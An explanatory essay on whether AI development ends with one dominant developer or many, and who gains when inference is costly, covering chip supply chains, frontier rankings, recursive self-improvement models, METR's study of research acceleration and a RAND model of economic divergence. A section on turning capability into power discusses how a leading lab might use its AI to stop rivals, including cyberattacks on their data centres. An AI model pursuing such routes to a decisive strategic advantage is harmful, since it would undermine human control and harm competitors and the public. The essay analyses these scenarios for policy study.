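# One dominant AGI or many AI systems, and who gains when AI is expensive to run

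## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do for pay. Several companies say their mission is to build it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether competition among developers (the companies and state projects that train AI models) will end with a single dominant system or several of similar strength. They also disagree about who keeps the value that AI creates when each answer uses costly computing power: the makers of chips, the cloud companies that rent out computers, the developers, the users, or the owners of capital in general.

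*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for AI models, uses one of the stricter definitions of AGI, the ability to perform any cognitive task that humans can. Korinek and Vipra add that the market for such models would be the whole economy, which is why the two questions matter beyond the technology industry.

The answer to the first question affects the answer to the second through price. For example, a company might be willing to pay up to *v* to have a contract checked, while a developer spends *c* on the computing power to check it. If the price *p* is between the two, the customer gains *v* − *p* and the developer earns *p* − *c*. A developer without rivals can choose *p*, limited mainly by the risk that a higher price will drive away the customers who value the work least. If a developer with close rivals charges much more than *c*, another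 can take its customers by charging slightly less, and the undercutting continues until *p* is just above *c*. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

Users may not get the gain, though, because *c* is also someone's income. If chips are plentiful, *c* stays near the cost of making and powering them, and users do well. If chips are short, competing developers bid against one another for them, *c* rises towards *v*, and most of the gain goes to the chip owners. That gain is scarcity rent, which means earnings above cost that go to the owner of something whose supply cannot grow quickly. A sole developer would also have an advantage here, since a chip seller with only one large customer has less room to raise its price.

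Korinek and Vipra described a market roughly like this in 2024. They wrote that many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Meanwhile, a Wells Fargo report put the American chip designer Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that do most AI calculation, at 98 percent. Both observations are now dated, and Korinek and Vipra warn that it is hard to tell whether a young industry with high fixed costs is selling below cost. But developers can evidently compete hard even when their suppliers face almost no competition.

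### Four ways to count

"One AI or many" can refer to running copies, distinct models, developers or owners, and each can give a different count. In a hypothetical market, three developers sell five models between them, and data centres run several million copies of those models at any moment. One investment group has a controlling stake in two of the developers, so there are only two independent owners. All the copies run on chips from a single designer, so all three developers depend on it.

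A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. An operator can load that file onto as many sets of chips as it can pay for, and each copy answers requests separately. The copies have the same abilities and the same faults from training. A million copies of a privately held model are therefore more like a large workforce under one employer than a million competitors.

Models outnumber developers because most developers sell several, at different strengths and prices. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a new version of its ranking in late October, the top five models came from two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

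People who argue about how the race will end usually count developers. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The number of developers can fall without any merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI alongside a licensing deal, one of several arrangements that Korinek and Vipra call "acquisitions-by-proxy".

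Owners are harder to count because one company can hold stakes in competing developers. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright and has also invested in its competitor Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra (2024) list similar stakes, including those of Microsoft and Nvidia in OpenAI and those of Alibaba and Tencent in the Chinese developer Moonshot. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) found that the largest listed American technology companies accounted for nearly 70 percent of all recent investment deals in AI models. Some developers try to prevent such overlaps. OpenAI, for example, insisted in its October 2024 funding round that investors not back its rivals.

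A stake in a developer also does not always bring control or an unlimited share of the profit. OpenAI's early investors accepted a cap on their returns, and any profit beyond the cap was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI later committed to replacing this arrangement, but it shows that the people who control a developer can be different from the people who profit from it. The first question is mostly about control, and the second is mostly about profit.

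Dominance can also extend beyond markets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A company could be the only seller of advanced AI and still lack this advantage, since governments could tax it, regulate it or break it up. Discussions of how such a lead might arise often focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then improves on that research.

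"Many" also has a looser meaning. The essay *Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts a "Singleton" future, which has a single ultra-powerful system, with a "Plural" one, in which almost everyone has access to many models. Access is separate from all four counts, because billions of people could use a model that one company makes and owns.

### Training, inference and tokens

A developer makes a model by training it. The developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting the model's weights until its predictions are good. The first and largest stage of training is pre-training. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then adapts the model to particular uses. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips and time on them.

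The two differ in how their costs behave. Training is a fixed cost: the developer pays it once, whether the model goes on to answer ten questions or ten billion. Inference has a marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more query. If training costs *F*, each query costs *c* and the developer answers *n* queries, the average cost of an answer is

*F* / *n* + *c*.

The first part shrinks as the number of queries grows, but the second does not. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could, for instance because a second firm would have to pay *F* again.

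Korinek and Vipra (2024) considered *c* low relative to *F*. They also raised the question of how many inferences per hour it takes to replace a human worker, and what those inferences cost in total. The answer determines how much the low *c* matters, because a small marginal cost multiplied by a very large number of queries can still be a large bill.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, or (*p* − *c*) / *p* in the notation above. It leaves out *F*, so a developer can report a healthy gross margin and still lose money every year if it spends more on training its next model than it earns from selling the current one.

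Developers usually price their models by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The number of tokens varies from query to query. Many current models write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, does so repeatedly. In Artificial Analysis's standard tests, Anthropic's strongest public model wrote 275 million tokens, while the median for comparable models was about 73 million, according to the profile *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost very different amounts to use for the same job.

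Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Meta released its Llama models this way, although its licence covered only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users, which excluded rival social networks. Running a model still costs money when its weights are free, because someone has to supply the compute.

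Open weights also complicate the counting, because one developer's model can have dozens of sellers. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). From then on, any cloud company with enough chips could offer the model if the licence allowed it. Companies selling the same model have the same reason to undercut one another as rival developers do.

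### The supply chain

A chatbot's answer depends on a long chain of companies, beginning with several that help make the chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Nvidia and others design processors, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors fast enough to keep them busy. Korinek and Vipra note that at several of these steps a single company comes close to a monopoly.

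According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, the chips are built into complete server racks, which data-centre operators install. The operators depend on suppliers of energy and of network links within and between data centres. Cloud providers then sell access to the working machines. The best-known American providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds in China and are building data centres abroad.

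Developers buy or rent this compute, add data and researchers, and produce models. Frost and colleagues treat data and the tools for handling it as a separate layer, which makes five: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Gambacorta and Shreeti drew the same divisions earlier in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*. For tracing where the money goes, it is often simpler to treat data as something developers buy or collect.

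Application companies build products on top of the models, such as a coding assistant or a tool that answers a shop's customers. They typically pay a model developer by the token and charge their own customers in some other way, perhaps by monthly subscription. The users, both people and firms, are at the end of the chain, and the companies at each layer keep part of what they pay. When an employer buys AI in place of staff, money it would have paid in wages goes to these companies instead. The second question therefore involves the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work.

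In practice, some companies work in several layers. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix are specialists, but most of the American giants are not. Frost and colleagues found that the publicly listed giants operated in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s, and more recently in three to four. They used a language model to read the companies' annual filings. Their count omits layers that a company fills only for its own use, so it probably understates how many layers these companies cover. Alphabet designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. Tencent has built its Hunyuan model into its cloud service and its messaging app WeChat. OpenAI and Anthropic do little chip or cloud business with outside customers and are building up capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

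It can be harder to work out who gains when one company designs the chips, runs the cloud and develops the AI, because there may be no prices between its departments to observe. When three separate companies do this work, the prices they charge each other show how the income is divided.

### Who stood at the frontier in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given time. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led the public tests. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A day later, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Google's newest model third. The Intelligence Index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and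 reasoning.

The ranking of models depends on the test and the week. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, including chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite weak results in software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index as recently as 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

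Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's company xAI, Muse Wonder from Meta and Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot were close behind. All three beat Gemini 4 Carbon on one test of office work, but not on the overall index. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, and Raschka estimated that it was about three months behind the best closed ones. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also publish strong open-weight models.

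All these rankings cover only public models, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they have not released. Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. Outsiders can therefore judge how far the first developer is ahead of the second only by comparing the models that both have released. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants developers to stop withholding their models. Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no developer may use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days.

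## Whether a self-improving AI could leave its rivals behind

Judging by their public models, the leading AI developers were weeks or months apart in December 2026. A lead that short would hardly matter in most industries, but it might in AI because of recursive self-improvement. The developer with the best model would also have the best automated researchers, which it could use to pull further ahead.

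### The argument for a single winner

Bostrom calls the end point a "singleton", a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. A dominant AI would be one kind of singleton, and an effective world government would be another. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI project might get there, in roughly these steps:

1. One project builds an AI that can do AI research about as well as its human staff.
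2. The AI helps to design a better version of itself. The new version is also better at research, so the next improvement arrives sooner.
3. Rivals are still working at human speed, and the gap between them and the leader widens.
4. Before any rival catches up, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The leader uses it to stop anyone else from building a comparable system.

Whether one project can leave its rivals behind depends a lot on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Two projects are unlikely to go through this transition at the same time if it takes days, but many will if it takes decades, and they can learn from one another. Bostrom thought a transition lasting months or years could involve one project or several at once.

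Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, made the case for a very fast transition in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that evolution produced the human brain, and brains produced science, but science has not let anyone build a much better brain. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be able to use each gain in intelligence to make further gains. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom sets off fewer than one more on average, but grows by itself if the average is even slightly above one. Yudkowsky therefore thought a single project might cross the critical point and outpace the rest of the world.

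Hanson replied that technology rarely improves like this. Most progress comes from many small innovations made in different places, few of them worth much alone. Companies sell, license and copy these innovations. A developer that tried to make every improvement itself would be competing with everyone else's combined output, so it would probably do better to trade. Hanson also thought that a capable mind depends less on a few deep insights about design than on a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills, which takes time to build up. In his view, the AI industry might grow extremely fast, with its members growing together.

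Today's models fit parts of both accounts. They needed enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson would expect, but a few general training methods turned that writing into abilities across many fields. Developers also do not trade everything. Anthropic redacted much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company said it did so because the details could help its competitors move faster.

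The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single winner could emerge without Yudkowsky's sudden jump. He considered a "soft takeoff", in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. At a hundred times the pace, a four-month lead would equal a 33-year lead in the Industrial Revolution, and an army with weapons 33 years newer than its enemy's would usually win. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. One weakness of any such argument is the assumption that the lead stays four months long when everything else speeds up. If rivals also use AI to copy and catch up, their delay might shrink to days.

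### What the leader would need

To turn a lead into dominance, a developer needs a head start that is long compared with one cycle of improvement, the time needed to invent, train and deploy a better AI researcher. A developer with a two-year lead and a one-month cycle would complete 24 cycles on its own, while one with a three-month lead and a six-month cycle would be only half a cycle ahead. Each cycle must also bring a large enough gain to keep the next one from slowing down. Finally, the leader needs time to turn better AI into control over events outside its own data centres before a rival completes the same cycles.

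Whether the cycles speed up depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research per day, but the easiest discoveries come early, so each further gain takes more work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) expresses the balance as a single number, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software quality here means how much capability a developer gets from a given set of chips.

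Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Each doubling of the total effort takes twice as much work as the one before. Meanwhile the software has become 2^*r* times better, so the work goes 2^*r* times faster. Each doubling therefore takes 2 / 2^*r* times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, the next ones go like this:

| *r* | Months per doubling of total research effort | Growth |
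|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | steady exponential |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | speeds up |

With *r* = 2, any number of doublings would take no more than 24 months in total, so the formula gives infinite capability at 24 months. A real system would reach some limit first, such as the amount of useful data, but growth could be very fast until then. Forethought concludes from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which means an *r* above 1. But the data come from research done mostly by people, and *r* may fall as the remaining problems get harder.

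### A three-month lead on two growth paths

Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader on the same path, so it reaches every level of capability three months later. One estimate of how fast that path rises comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measured the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For mostly software tasks, this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months. If capability keeps growing at that rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of

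2^(3 / 3.6) ≈ 1.8

and the factor never changes. When the leader can do 27-hour tasks, which is about the level of the best public models in the study, the follower can do 15-hour tasks.

Now suppose growth is accelerating towards a date *T*, and capability is proportional to 1 / (*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present. With time in months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

(*T* − *t* + 3) / (*T* − *t*).

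Twelve months before *T*, this ratio is 15 / 12, or 1.25. One month before *T*, it is 4 / 1, or 4. Some accelerating paths are steeper. With *r* = 2 in the simple model above, software quality is proportional to 1 / (*T* − *t*)², so both ratios are squared, to about 1.6 and 16.

On the 1 / (*T* − *t*) path, the leader's advantage stays below the steady path's 1.8 until about four months before *T*. A close race today is therefore weak evidence that the race will stay close. But the gap would be temporary, because the follower would reach whatever limit stops the leader's growth three months after the leader does. The leader would then lose any advantage it had not already used.

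These ratios are only a rough guide to capability, because a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

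The growth rate seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

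### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to seeing whether a leading developer's progress is accelerating. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

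METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

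Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for this difference besides Anthropic pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than other companies' are.

People outside the company would have trouble seeing the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump in otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks the results for unreleased models rule out that explanation.

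Acceleration helps the leader against its rivals only if its own AI is more useful for research than theirs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a better model can help. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

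This was a pilot with a single task, and a rival company could have paid to use Fable 5. A developer gets an advantage from its best model only while it keeps that model to itself. Patel proposes that developers release their internal models before building on them, which would remove much of that advantage.

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its researchers use AI. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its employees still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company expected overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments, because AI research has many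 potential bottlenecks.

In November OpenAI published a second report, estimating how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with only 25 percent when writing the code that serves models to users.

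In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such figures undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He compared the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI and Google completed 80 percent of the time with the length that METR's test results would imply for the same models. The implied length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam discusses the objections that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be further ahead. His comparison mostly shows that agents are still unreliable in ordinary research work, but this may not last, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

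### Limits from compute, judgement and training time

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas, and adding more of these systems does not add more chips. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the Anthropic study, shows how much this could matter in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She starts from the finding that AI has doubled the pace of progress and calculates how much extra research labour this must have taken.

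Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so with fixed compute for experiments, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Algorithms would then need four to nine times as much labour to improve two to three times as fast. Because new ideas get harder to find, she puts the figure at about ten times. Anthropic employees informally estimated that they were getting about twelve times as much labour.

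On these assumptions, ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. The same square-root rule would also change the table above. If AI labour improved but experiments still needed as much compute, *r* would have to exceed 2, rather than 1, for growth to speed up. That requirement is probably too strict, since better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out a view he has heard from economists, that extra labour achieves little unless compute grows faster too. But he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, which need more chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

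Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even without a runaway loop. If a three-month lead did not shrink, it would then equal six to nine months of progress at the old rate.

Choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming every time. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The comparison was the best human attempt on each problem, drawn from a group of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as those experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

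This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of a runaway loop driven by better research choices alone rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive. However, they also found that the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, showed no acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

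Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick, clear feedback. AI does worse when good work is harder to recognise. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

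The research group Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A developer might therefore automate most of its coding and experiments but still choose what to work on at human speed.

Training time also limits how quickly an AI can improve itself. Pre-training a frontier model can take months, so an AI that designs a better model in an afternoon still has to wait for the training run to finish. If a run takes three months, a leader that is three months ahead completes one run before the follower can start the same one. Fine-tuning takes less time, and engineers can change the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, in days. More efficient algorithms could also shorten pre-training, but developers often use such gains to train a more capable model instead. A three-month lead would cover many cycles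 of improvement only if most of the improvement came from quicker changes such as fine-tuning and new software.

### Turning capability into power

Even a large gap in capability would not by itself stop a rival from training its next model. The leader would have to use its AI to stop the rival, and some ways of doing that are much faster than others. Winning political influence or buying up most of the world's chips would probably take years, by which time a follower three months behind would have caught up. A cyberattack on rivals' data centres could work within days, but the defenders would have their own AI, which on the steady path would be only three months behind the attacker's.

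The leader would also face more than one opponent. Several followers could share research or pool their computing power, and together they might have far more chips than the leader. Governments can seize data centres or cut off their electricity. The more clearly one developer seemed to be heading for dominance, the more reason the others would have to cooperate against it. The single-winner argument therefore depends most on the fastest and least visible routes to power.

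Nobody knows how much more capable than its rivals an AI must be to dominate them, and the outcome depends largely on the answer. The conclusion of Langley's *Singleton Attractor* (May 2026), for example, rests heavily on an assumed threshold. With the three-month lead, a leader on the steady path is always about 1.8 times as capable as its rivals, which is enough if dominance takes a factor of 1.5 but never enough if it takes a factor of 2. On the path that follows 1 / (*T* − *t*), the leader passes a factor of 2 three months before *T* but does not reach a factor of 10 until the last ten days.

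## How use and reinvestment can turn a lead into dominance

A leader might also pull away without recursive self-improvement. Widely used AI brings in data, which can make the next model better, and income, which can pay for more chips. If these gains are large enough, a temporary lead can keep growing.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, works out how large they would have to be. He adapts Bostrom's term to describe a "decisive economic advantage", in which the economy itself keeps widening an early lead in AI, whether or not the leader intends to dominate anyone, until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance.

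### Four gaps between a leader and a follower

Sytsma's equations describe two "blocs", which could be single countries or groups of them. He assumes that AI can do every kind of paid work as a perfect substitute for people, a stricter condition than doing nearly all intellectual work. He then follows four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- Technology (Δ*x*) is how much each unit of labour produces, whether the labour is human or AI.
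- Deployment (Δ*z*) is how much AI labour the economy uses relative to its human workforce.
- Hardware (Δ*h*) is the capacity to run AI.
- Capital (Δ*κ*) is the value of factories, buildings and other ordinary equipment per worker.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

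With a prime for the yearly rate of change, the first three gaps follow these equations:

Δ*x*′ = *φ* + *λx* Δ*x* + *β* min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

Δ*z*′ = *ξ* + *ρ* Δ*x* + *λz* Δ*z* − *τ* max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

Δ*h*′ = *ψ* + *λh* Δ*h* + *μ* Δ*y*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* are the leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware. They last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. After that, the outcome depends on the other parameters:

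| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *λx* | Below zero, how fast rivals close the technology gap; above zero, how fast better AI widens it by building better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *β* | How much running AI at scale improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *λz* | How fast a deployment lead fades as the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
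| *τ* | How strongly a lack of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *μ* | How much an income lead speeds up the growth of the hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *λh* | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |

The "min" in the first equation means a bloc learns only from AI it can run. The *τ* term is zero until the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead.

The remaining variable, Δ*y*, is the gap in income per person:

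Δ*y* = 0.3 Δ*κ* + 0.7 (Δ*x* + Δ*z*)

If investors respond quickly, the capital gap grows to match the technology and deployment gaps combined, and Δ*y* is simply Δ*x* + Δ*z*. For example, a leader with twice the technology and 1.5 times the deployment has three times the income. If investors respond slowly, the leader has only about 2.2 times the income at first. The capital gap then approaches the income gap at the rate old equipment wears out, 7 to 12 percent a year. Slow investment delays the leader, but it does not stop a technology and deployment gap that is already self-reinforcing.

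### When learning from use outruns imitation

Suppose the head start is over, there are plenty of chips, and AI does not improve itself. This leaves two equations:

Δ*x*′ = *λx* Δ*x* + *β* Δ*z*

Δ*z*′ = *ρ* Δ*x* + *λz* Δ*z*

Both *λx* and *λz* are negative, so each gap would shrink on its own. But a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of *ρ* / |*λz*|, the level at which the gains from better technology exactly offset the losses. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of *βρ* / (*λxλz*). If this is more than 1, the original gap produces more than it needs to maintain itself, and both gaps grow. The condition for divergence is therefore

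*βρ* > *λxλz*.

Developers learn from the use of their technology, and better technology attracts more use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, and it is also known as the data flywheel. It can turn a lead into dominance only if it is strong enough to outweigh imitation and saturation.

For example, let *λx* = −0.15 and *λz* = −0.20, so that the right-hand side is 0.03. The log gaps eventually grow at a yearly rate of

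½ [*λx* + *λz* + √((*λx* − *λz*)² + 4*βρ*)].

| *β* and *ρ* | *βρ* | What happens to the log gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 0.01 | halves about every 10 years |
| 0.2 each | 0.04 | doubles about every 26 years |
| 0.5 each | 0.25 | doubles about every 2 years |

The second and third rows are both above the threshold, but a leader that starts with 1.5 times the follower's income takes about 90 years to reach a hundredfold lead in the second row and seven or eight years in the third. Few economic relationships stay constant for 90 years, so crossing the threshold does not by itself mean that dominance is near.

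The equations also assume that imitation works at the same rate however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some runaway gaps would grow large but then level off.

### How a chip shortage can protect the leader

The leader can't keep widening its lead in deployment without eventually widening its lead in hardware. A chip shortage slows it at first, because it can't deploy as much AI as it wants and so learns less from use. But it also has more income than its rivals to spend on chips, and the new chips let it run more AI, learn more and earn more.

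With hardware as the limit, Δ*h* takes the place of Δ*z*. If capital adjusts quickly, the equations become

Δ*x*′ = *λx* Δ*x* + *β* Δ*h*

Δ*h*′ = *μ* Δ*x* + (*λh* + *μ*) Δ*h*

These have the same form as before, so the gaps grow if

*βμ* > *λx* (*λh* + *μ*).

Reinvestment, *μ*, helps the leader by turning better technology into hardware and by offsetting part of the natural decay of the hardware lead. Sytsma derives the same inequality for fast capital in Appendix A. Satisfying it is also enough to cause divergence when capital is slow, because that violates one of the appendix's stability conditions for that case.

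In one example, *λx* = −0.15, *λh* = −0.20 and *β* = 0.5. With *μ* = 0.1, the log gap doubles about every seven years. Sytsma equates this value of *μ* with putting an extra 10 percent of GDP a year into AI infrastructure, the scale of a wartime mobilisation. With *μ* = 0.003, which roughly matches the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, the lead fades. The lead starts to grow instead of fading at between 4 and 5 percent of GDP, so in this example reinvestment becomes a barrier only at many times the 2025 level of spending.

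A follower facing this barrier could have equally good models and still be unable to run them widely. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives the example of DeepSeek, whose R1 model appeared to match the best American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. R1 narrowed the gap in capability without narrowing the gap in data centres.

The equations leave out the price of chips. In a shortage, that price would rise, and much of the leader's extra spending would go to chipmakers as profit. The leader could still outbid the follower for a larger share of the supply, but each dollar would buy less of an advantage.

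### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma tried many combinations. He considered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow capital, and ran 500 simulations of each version, 4,000 in all. In each simulation, he drew every uncertain parameter independently, with all values in its range equally likely, and followed the two blocs for 20 years.

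The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 2,024 runs (51 percent). At that point, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. The share of runs that reached this point ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62 percent, with a 24-month head start and fast capital.

The blocs converged in 21 percent of runs. In the other 28 percent they diverged, but so slowly that the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. This fits the two inequalities, since neither contains the head start.

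Self-improvement was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap. Sytsma attributes 80 of the other 82 to reinvestment in hardware and two to the development flywheel alone. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

The flywheel did poorly even though its condition is often met. Without self-improvement, *βρ* exceeds *λxλz* in about 86 percent of combinations within the table's ranges. But as AI use grows, the leader usually runs short of chips. Sytsma classified each run by what was driving it when it crossed the hundredfold line, and by then the driver was usually reinvestment.

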